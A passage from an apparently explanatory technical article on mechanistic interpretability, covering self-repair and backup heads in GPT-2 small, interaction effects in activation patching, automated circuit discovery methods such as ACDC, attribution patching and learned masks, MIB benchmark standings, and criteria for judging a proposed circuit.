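Negative name movers also compensate for the knockout, along with backup heads. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the knockout, and found that the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the recovery. These heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads predict, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. Backup heads compensate because the name movers' output normally reduces their attention to the name. Without that output, they attend to the name more and copy it.

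### Is dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

Other layers still compensated. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the model's original answer. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

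Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout could have strengthened it in GPT-2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the repair of head 9.9 grew with further training on the name task. The researchers suspected that dropout had increased the number of backup heads, but left the question for future work. "The Hydra Effect" conjectures that ordinary training occasionally breaks components and so rewards robustness even without dropout.

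#### Repair without a backup

Some compensation needs no such pressure. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single heads on ordinary text and measured

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 to the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

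Part of the repair came from the final layer norm. Removing a head usually reduces the spread of the residual stream, so the layer norm enlarges everything that remains:

new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit − lost contribution)

Here S and S′ are the spread before and after the removal. If the old logit were 15, the lost contribution 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ 1.02, the new logit would be 14.79. It would fall by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later component had responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

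Another part of the self-repair came from neurons that erase what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. A few neurons often accounted for much of this erasure, but they differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

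They also considered a more speculative idea, that many layers can do the same job and a later layer does it if an earlier one hasn't. In support, they found that backup heads started copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired at all.

#### Counterweights in the clean model

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensation has a single explanation: the compensating components already oppose the signal in the clean model, and removing the signal releases that opposition.

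They tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' signal by a dose λ, where 1 is the clean value, −1 is the value from the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit (a neuron or another direction in the weights) contributed to the verdict:

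contribution = own + γλ

Most units changed steadily with the dose, whereas a true backup would contribute nothing until the signal had mostly gone and then switch on. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning the unit opposed the signal. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted the formula, and all seven opposed the signal.

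The researchers selected units that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units. The straight line also holds only for doses between −1 and 1. In this task, layer norm rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest, so how much each cause contributes seems to depend on the setting.

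Dropout is therefore not a general explanation, but it may still have influenced GPT-2. Training the same model with and without dropout would test this directly.

### Capping the toy network

A small change to the earlier toy network shows how two paths can interact even when no component compensates. The components stay the same, but the output can't exceed 8:

A = 2x

B = 3A + x

y = min(8, A + B + x)

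The clean input is again 1 and the corrupted input 0.

| Experiment | Sum before the cap | y | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 10 | 8 | – |
| Path patching, A to y | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Path patching, A to B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both paths | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The direct path from A now appears to contribute nothing, because the clean sum exceeds the cap by exactly the amount the path supplies. But if the path through B is already corrupted, corrupting the direct path lowers y from 4 to 2. The direct path's effect is therefore 0 or 2, depending on whether the path through B is corrupted. Freezing B doesn't help, because the cap is applied after the two paths join.

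The interaction effect is the part of the joint result that the separate results leave out:

interaction = fall from both − fall from the first − fall from the second = 6 − 0 − 4 = 2

A positive value means that the two patches together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The value is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the OR gate and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the AND gate.

The interaction term introduced earlier compares one component with everything that bypasses it, and it has the opposite sign. It equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect. In the capped network, noising A lowers y by 6. Denoising A raises y from 0 to 8, because B becomes 6 and the sum reaches the cap. The term is therefore 6 − 8 = −2. Redundancy makes the term negative, and dependence on other components makes it positive.

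### Interactions in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the term for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts for the name task. Their corrupted prompts contained three newly drawn names. In this selection from their results, a positive score means that the logit difference fell under noising or rose under denoising.

| Head | Role | Noising | Denoising | Interaction term |
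|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | −1.61 | 0.37 |

(The figures are rounded, so some rows are off by 0.01.)

Head 9.9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising but only twelfth by noising. Its clean output alone can supply "Mary" to a corrupted run, but corrupting it in a clean run leaves other sources of the name. The induction head ranks higher by noising than by denoising, because its signal doesn't help in a sentence that doesn't contain "Mary".

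Heimersheim and Nanda say that backup behaviour is usually incomplete, so if other components restore 70% of an effect, the remaining 30% may still be large enough to notice. Rushing and Nanda add that circuit discovery only has to separate important from unimportant components, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. But this is not always enough. Noising head 9.6, one of the main name movers, improved the model's score, so a researcher relying on that result would have grouped it with the heads that work against the right answer.

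#### Why distance matters

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction term depends on how far apart the clean and corrupted activations are:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it. H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation, or how far it departs from a straight line. For example, suppose the later computation squares its input, and the two changes are the numbers m and b. The interaction is then (m + b)² − m² − b² = 2mb. Doubling both changes quadruples the interaction, and it is zero if either change is zero.

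The researchers also moved the patched activations of six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance the activations had moved.

Noising and denoising agree better when the clean and corrupted prompts are more similar. On a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three new names was 0.15.

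However, choosing similar prompts can hide the effects of some components. With swapped names, noising would leave all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three new names. These heads contribute almost entirely through interaction, which this prompt pair suppresses.

Some of the models that researchers use to evaluate circuit-finding methods also have little interaction between components. Of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, 99 showed practically none. A method that works well on these models may do worse on a trained language model.

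#### More than two components

For a larger group, the total damage is the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more components. Three components have four such subsets, while the 26 heads of the name circuit have about 67 million. Individual scores therefore can't predict the total damage for a whole group.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact, since corrupting them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, so corrupting them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

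### Components that cancel

Two components can also have opposite effects without interacting. If one adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, patching both at once leaves the logit difference unchanged, although patching either alone has a large effect. A researcher who patches whole layers or large groups could therefore overlook both.

Cancellation can also make a circuit look complete when it isn't. Suppose the helpful heads add 6.0 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 2.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit with helpful heads that add 3.5 and no harmful heads would match the full model's score exactly but miss more than 40% of the helpful contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Scoring with KL divergence reduces the problem because it counts changes in either direction.

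If the second component reads the first, patching the first can have no effect at all. "The Hydra Effect" illustrates this with a small model in which x normally equals the input u:

y = x + f(x, u)

The total effect of setting x to 0 on y is zero in two different cases. Under erasure, f is always −x, so y is 0 before and after. Under self-repair, f is 0 when x has its normal value u and becomes u when x is set to 0, so y is u before and after. The cases differ in the clean run, where f cancels x under erasure but contributes nothing under self-repair.

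Whether a component is harmful may depend on other components. Noising head 10.7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this gain halved to 0.62 when the S-inhibition head 8.6 was already corrupted. When the name movers were corrupted, noising head 10.7 lowered the logit difference by 0.27, so the head had become helpful.

### Remedies and their costs

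The most direct remedy is to patch components at the same time and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 small's circuit for later years, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so each layer partly compensates when only the other is ablated.

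Comparing the effects of ablating heads together and individually requires a continuous score. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models on questions about images that conflict with their prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, ablating any single head did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. This shows that many heads contribute to the answer, but not that they compensate for one another. Each head could make a small, independent contribution, and the answer could change only when enough of them are ablated.

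Testing every combination quickly becomes too expensive. The table gives the number of patched runs for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small:

| Method | Patched runs |
|---|---|
| Each head, one direction | 144 |
| Each head, noising and denoising | 288 |
| Every pair of heads, one direction | 10,296 |
| Every set of three heads, one direction | 487,344 |

Patching in both directions takes much less compute, and a gap between the two results shows that a component interacts with something, but not what it interacts with. For example, induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interaction terms, but their interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs.

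Patching after a knockout is more specific. Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen group of heads removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. With the three name movers removed, this requires two runs for each of the other 141 heads plus two shared runs, or 284 runs. This ranking placed a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best ranking based on the intact model alone did so 67% of the time.

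This test favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups by their effect after the same knockout. Two further checks are more independent. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the outputs of the heads they had found at their original values. The logit difference fell sharply, so the model had been relying on those heads' response to the removal.

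The method requires the researcher to know which group to remove, and the knockout itself may put the model in an unusual state. It also doesn't settle what counts as a backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups resembling name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. When the name movers weren't working, the effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switched from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. These are total effects, while Wang and colleagues measured direct effects on the logits, so the two results are compatible. Still, some of the eight heads seem to copy names even when the name movers are working.

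Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the layer norm or using path patching to limit an intervention's side effects. This measures a component's direct effect more cleanly, but it doesn't show how well the model would perform without the component. Holding only some later parts fixed can also cause compensation elsewhere. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) restrict later neurons to their normal ranges to test whether an intervention relies on unusual activity, and they warn that layers after those neurons may compensate for the restriction.

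## How does iterative pruning combine with patching?

One way to find a circuit is to start at the output and work backwards, adding components. Pruning instead starts with the whole model and removes components until only the important ones remain. Engineers mostly prune networks to make them smaller or faster, but in circuit research a removed component stays in the model and its output is replaced with the one it produces on the corrupted input. Each removal is therefore also a patching experiment.

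### Deleting one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies clean and corrupted prompts, a graph G of the model and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works from output to input:

1. Run the corrupted prompts and store every component's output. Let the current circuit H be the whole graph.
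2. Start at the output node and move back through the graph, one node at a time.
3. For each edge into the node, run the clean prompts with that edge corrupted, so that the receiver reads the sender's stored output. Keep every edge deleted so far corrupted too, and let everything else recompute.
4. Delete the edge for good if KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ. Otherwise restore it.

The KL divergence is averaged over the prompts, and the edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

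Each ACDC test resembles path patching from one sender to one receiver. But path patching tests every route in an otherwise intact model, while ACDC tests each edge in a model without the edges it has already deleted. If two edges carry the same information, the second therefore becomes important once ACDC deletes the first.

#### The 2023 results

In the best-known result, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on the later-year task. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had traced by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. The manual circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, so ACDC found about a quarter of them.

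That run used the probability difference between right and wrong years instead of KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC at many thresholds and used the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation, to measure how well it separated the manual circuit's edges from the rest. On this task ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence but only 0.461 with the probability difference. So the 68-edge circuit is a good result from a metric that did poorly across thresholds overall.

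On the name task, an ACDC run with a threshold of 0.0575 took 8 minutes and kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. It missed the negative name movers. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 recovered them, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included previously undocumented heads. With logit difference as the metric, ACDC didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold, because corrupting them raises the logit difference and so the algorithm deletes them.

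### How the order of tests changes the circuit

The capped toy network shows how ACDC can return different circuits for the same model:

A = 2x

B = 3A + x

y = min(8, A + B + x)

The graph has six edges: x→A, x→B, A→B, x→y, A→y and B→y. The clean input is 1, which gives y = 8, and every corrupted value is 0. Suppose the algorithm deletes an edge if doing so moves y less than 0.5 further from 8. The table shows y in each test for two orders of testing the edges, which differ only in whether A→y or x→y comes first.

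| Test | A→y first | y | Decision | x→y first | y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→y | 8 | Delete | x→y | 8 | Delete |
| 2 | x→y | 7 | Keep | A→y | 7 | Keep |
| 3 | B→y | 1 | Keep | B→y | 2 | Keep |
| 4 | A→B | 2 | Keep | A→B | 3 | Keep |
| 5 | x→B | 7 | Keep | x→B | 8 | Delete |
| 6 | x→A | 2 | Keep | x→A | 0 | Keep |

If pruning tests A→y first, it removes only that edge and leaves a circuit of five edges. If it tests x→y first, it removes x→y and later x→B, leaving four edges. Both circuits output 8, so we can't use their scores to choose which one better describes the network.

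The sum before the cap is 10, which is 2 above the cap. Deleting A→y removes all of this excess, so every later deletion lowers the output. Deleting x→y removes only 1, and x→B contributes exactly the remaining 1, so deleting x→B as well leaves the output unchanged.

The threshold also limits only the loss from each deletion, and small losses can add up. With a threshold of 1.5, both orders end with the chain x→A→B→y, which outputs 6. That is a total loss of 2, although no single deletion caused a loss of more than 1.

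In real models, Conmy and colleagues let the researcher choose the testing order. They normally tested later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. For a small model continuing repeated text, they got better circuits by testing lower-numbered heads first. They also built a one-layer transformer in which two heads form the inputs of an OR gate. ACDC deleted whichever head it tested first but still kept the other, whereas ordinary noising misses both.

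### Automatic path patching

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges if queries, keys and values count separately. A cheaper option is to automate path patching between heads. Oh and Demberg did this with a fixed number of heads per stage. Andersen and colleagues instead adapted a procedure from Zhang and Nanda in which the number depends on how far the strongest effects stand out:

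1. Use the logits as the receiver and measure the effect of every head.
2. Put the heads that pass a threshold on a list of receivers.
3. Take one head off the list, add it to the circuit, and measure the effect of every earlier head on it.
4. Add any new heads that pass the threshold to the list, and repeat from step 3 until the list is empty.

A head with effect x passes if

|x| − |mean| > K × SD

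where the mean and standard deviation (SD) are those of all the effects measured for that receiver. For example, if the mean is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.05 and K is 2, a head needs an effect above 0.12 in either direction. Because the rule uses absolute values, it can keep heads that work against the right answer.

Andersen and colleagues found the scores noisier in early layers, so they add 2/√(lH) to K, where l is the sender's layer and H is the number of heads per layer. In GPT-2 small, a K of 2 becomes 2.58 in the first layer and 2.17 in the eleventh. They also require at least one effect on each receiver to exceed a fixed minimum. Without this minimum, the rule could select the largest of many negligible effects.

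The circuit still depends heavily on these settings. Across 16 combinations of K and the minimum effect, the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small ranged from 13 to 115 heads. With all other heads corrupted, the smallest circuit recovered 27% of the model's logit difference and the largest 114%. Andersen and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that recovered at least 75%, which had 21 heads and recovered 96.95%. It contained 14 of the 15 heads in a circuit they had found by manual path patching.

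### Pruning before path patching

Ordinary pruning methods are much faster because they need only a few forward passes for the whole model. Andersen and colleagues used one called FLAP, which scores each attention head using the size of its weights and statistics of its activations, then removes the lowest-scoring heads.

On its own, FLAP tended to remove heads that respond only to particular patterns, such as induction heads. Andersen and colleagues therefore developed a contrastive version that compares activations on clean and corrupted prompts:

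score = |W| × ‖X(clean) − X(corrupted)‖

W is a weight, X is the activation it multiplies, and the double bars mean the length of the difference. A head with the same activations on both prompts gets a score of zero.

Their pseudocode instead scores the head on each set of prompts and subtracts one score from the other, which can give a different result. If the activations were (3, 4) on the clean prompt and (4, 3) on the corrupted one, the formula would use their difference, which has length 1.41. Both activations have length 5, so subtracting scores based on length would give zero. Anyone repeating the work would need to check which version the code uses.

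#### Why pruning isn't enough

Even the contrastive version of FLAP produced circuits that were too large. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, it needed 38 heads to reach 74.78% of the full model's performance, while path patching reached 74.74% with five. Ordinary FLAP needed 87 heads to reach 72.98%.

A pruning score measures how active a head is, or how much its activity changes between prompts, but not how the change affects the answer. A head may respond strongly to a new name even if later components don't use its output. Each head also gets a separate score, so the scores can't show that one head matters because another uses its output.

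#### Accelerated Path Patching

Andersen and colleagues therefore use pruning only to narrow the search, in a method they call Accelerated Path Patching. They prune the model once with each version of FLAP, merge the two sets of surviving heads, and run automatic path patching on the merged set. Merging helps because some heads that matter to a task, such as previous-token heads, behave similarly on the clean and corrupted prompts.

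Pruning removes at least 60% of the heads and stops just before a sudden drop in performance. A fixed limit of 75% is also tested.

They report that merging reduced the number of heads to search by 56% on average, but their detailed results suggest that the average is about 65% and that 56% is the smallest reduction among the 20 combinations of model and task. The method took between 59.63% and 93.27% less time than path patching on the full model. The largest saving corresponds to about 15 times less computation.

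The resulting circuits were often different:

| Model and task | Path patching | Accelerated version | Original heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 21 heads, 96.95% | 19 heads, 82.47% | 85.71% |
| GPT-2 small, years | 8 heads, 79.65% | 18 heads, 76.71% | 87.50% |
| GPT-2 large, names | 193 heads, 92.60% | 92 heads, 68.33% | 47.66% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 62 heads, 76.33% | 36 heads, 76.26% | 56.45% |

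(Percentages in the middle columns are shares of the full model's logit difference.)

In GPT-2 large, most of the loss happened before path patching began. The merged set contained only 53.37% of the heads that path patching finds in the full model, and the later search can't bring back a head that pruning has removed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the accelerated version performed equally well with 26 fewer heads, so path patching's own circuit was not the smallest possible, and low overlap with it is not always a failure.

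### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without running it. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an activation moves slightly from its current value. Multiplying the gradient by the full distance from the clean to the corrupted activation gives an estimate of the patch's effect:

L(patched) − L(clean) ≈ (e(corrupted) − e(clean)) · ∂L/∂e

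Here L is the metric, such as the logit difference, and e is the activation being replaced. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this estimate to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching, keeps the k edges whose estimates have the largest absolute values. It scores all the edges together using two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

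On two of three tasks, the method was better than ACDC at distinguishing the edges of manually traced circuits from other edges. But its estimates of patching effects were inaccurate. On the docstring task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large.

#### Where the estimate fails

Attribution patching from the clean run can't use ACDC's usual metric, KL divergence from the full model. The method relies on the gradient at the clean activation, which describes only the effect of small changes. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

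The capped toy network has the same problem. On the clean input, the sum is 10 and the cap is 8, so a slight change in any component leaves y at 8. All the gradients are zero, even though corrupting B→y lowers y to 3.

One remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses five points, which makes edge attribution patching five times slower. In the toy network, the sum is below the cap for 80% of the way from x = 1 to x = 0. The gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.8. The table gives the resulting scores for the three edges into y, as estimated falls in y:

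| Edge | Real patch | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→y | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| B→y | 5 | 0 | 5.6 |
| x→y | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Integrated gradients disagree with the real patches for all three edges, yet they lead to a better circuit. Real patching gives A→y and x→y a score of zero because the input to y is 2 above the cap, so removing either edge alone doesn't change y. Deleting both would lower y to 7. Integrated gradients rank A→y second, and keeping it along with B→y restores y to 8. Something similar may happen in language models, since the circuits in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* were highly faithful even though the scores didn't closely match real patching effects.

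Other variants obtain gradients differently. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the two inputs with a path that adjusts to the gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which changes the rules of the backward pass, and reports that it works well for edges between large components.

#### Correcting the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. If δ is the change in the activation, the error is

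error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. It describes how the gradient itself changes. Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

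Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the original estimate. If attribution patching estimates an effect of 1.0 and the quadratic term is −0.4, the score is 0.4 and the corrected estimate is 0.6. A score near 1 means the correction could cancel or double the estimate. Calculating the correction takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass, so they suggest applying it only to components with high scores.

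For large changes, the patch is divided into steps, and the gradient and curvature are recalculated at each one. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. In the toy network, the basic correction would fail because both the gradient and the curvature are zero on the clean input. Dividing the corruption of B→y into five steps gives an estimated fall of 4.2, close to the true value of 5.

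Estimating the effects of single patches more accurately still misses interactions between components, so gradients are most useful for choosing what to test with actual patches. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues used edge attribution patching to shrink the graph, then ran ACDC on what remained. This identified the edges of the circuit found by hand better than edge attribution patching alone.

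### Learning a mask

Another way to prune is to train a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each clean activation the model keeps:

activation = m × clean + (1 − m) × corrupted

The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the mask. In the version that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC, called Subnetwork Probing, training minimises

KL divergence from the full model + λ × penalty for the components kept

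A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the researcher rounds every mask value to 0 or 1. Because training adjusts many components together, it can respond to their joint effects, but it can still miss part of the circuit. On the OR gate, Subnetwork Probing found only one of the two inputs, as ACDC did, and it also added several unnecessary nodes.

Masks can also be awkward to train. The results depend on λ and other settings, and each circuit size needs a separate mask. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, avoid this by learning one ranking for all sizes. At each training step they draw a random budget k and set

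mᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where sᵢ is the learned score of component i and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They choose c so that the mask values add up to k. With four components scored 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a budget of 2, c is 0 and the mask values are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12.

They then measure how well the partly corrupted model performs and adjust the scores. Since k keeps changing, a component gets a high score if it helps circuits of many sizes. At the end, they can build a circuit of any size from the top-scoring components, so each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. Training separate masks for the different sizes took about 50 times as much compute.

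### Standings on the MIB benchmark

These methods were hard to compare because each study chose its own tasks and scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard and a hidden test set. Its circuit track covers 12 combinations of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks include the name task, arithmetic and science questions.

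For each method, the benchmark builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It corrupts everything outside the circuit and calculates faithfulness with the same rescaling as an ordinary patching score, so 1 matches the full model. Two numbers summarise the results over all sizes:

- **CPR** (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better.
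- **CMD** (circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding components that help the model do well, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

At the launch in April 2025, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. These are some of the CMD scores:

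| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Real patching was narrowly the best method on GPT-2 small but did much worse on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they could run it on only a few examples. They add that patching measures each edge independently, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

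By October 2025, a combination of methods led the leaderboard on both scores. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes how this approach initializes a learned edge mask from gradient-based scores, then combines the result with three versions of edge attribution patching.

As of September 2026, Matryoshka attribution ranked first with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score only about 1, so the winning circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

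Arora and colleagues acknowledge that high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide low faithfulness at others, and that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits. Sizes from 50% to 100% of the edges make up half the score, while sizes up to 10% make up a tenth. A random ranking scores about 0.25 from the sizes above 50% alone.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared its method, JuntaLearner, with the released Matryoshka circuits on the benchmark's public test data. Matryoshka had the higher CPR, mostly because it overshot the full model. On CMD, which penalises overshooting, JuntaLearner averaged about 0.24 and Matryoshka about 0.92. But Matryoshka's faithfulness rose earlier, so it was better at finding small circuits that perform the task. Its leaderboard lead is good evidence that it finds components that promote the right answer, but not that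 it reproduces the model's normal behaviour.

JuntaLearner also trains scores by gradient descent, but it corrupts the proposed circuit instead of everything outside it. It samples sets of components, corrupts each set, measures the damage, and raises the scores of the components in the most damaging sets. The sets start large, so that a component and its backup can be in the same set, and shrink during training. The method can also freeze some later components at their clean values to stop them from compensating for the corruption.

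Freezing changes which name movers in GPT-2 small appear to matter more. Without it, corrupting the main name movers as a group lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while corrupting their backups lowered it by 0.74. Averaged over many choices of what to freeze, the reductions were 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

The gains were smaller in a wider comparison on 15 combinations of model and task. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner scored about the same as ranking heads by ordinary noising, and freezing every eligible later head made its results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage over patching each head was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task and patching every head took 97 minutes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that training was two to eight times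 slower than patching on the two smaller models.

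## How is a proposed circuit tested?

A search procedure will return a circuit for almost any task, so researchers need separate evidence that the circuit explains the behaviour. The usual test is to run the circuit alone and compare its score with the full model's. Wang and colleagues applied this test and two stricter ones to their name circuit in GPT-2 small.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

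Let M be the full model, C a proposed circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when only C works normally. Wang and colleagues calculate F(C) by replacing the output of every head outside C with its average over the three-name sentences. If K is a set of components, C∖K is the circuit with K also switched off.

A circuit is faithful if it scores about as well alone as the full model does, so that this gap is small:

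|F(M) − F(C)|

It is complete if the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage. For every set K inside the circuit, this gap should be small:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

It is minimal if it contains no idle parts. For every component v, there should be some set K of other components for which switching off v makes a large difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and outputs 1 if either chain works. C₁ alone is faithful because it outputs 1, as the full model does. But it is incomplete, because if K is all of C₁, switching off K leaves an empty circuit that outputs 0, while the model still has C₂ and outputs 1. The two chains together are complete. They are also minimal, because once C₂ is off, switching off any component of C₁ breaks the only remaining chain, and vice versa.

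The 26-head circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance, with a logit difference within 0.46 of the model's 3.56. Completeness was harder to check because the 26 heads have too many subsets to test all of them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps. They then built subsets greedily, adding whichever component widened the gap most. These subsets had gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. Most mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues left the reason for the gaps to future work.

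For minimality, every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K, which is a low threshold of about 0.04. The criterion needs only one suitable K per head, so it admits backup heads that matter mainly after a knockout. More generally, *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that these three criteria sound reasonable in words but can give counterintuitive results as formulas.

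Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit with half as many heads as the one they published. It leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three heads with less clear roles. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was at least as good as the published circuit. Switching off random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. For example, when the name movers are switched off, the full model can fall back on backup heads that the naive circuit doesn't have. The published circuit is the better account, but it is also incomplete, because the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

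### What the 87% depends on

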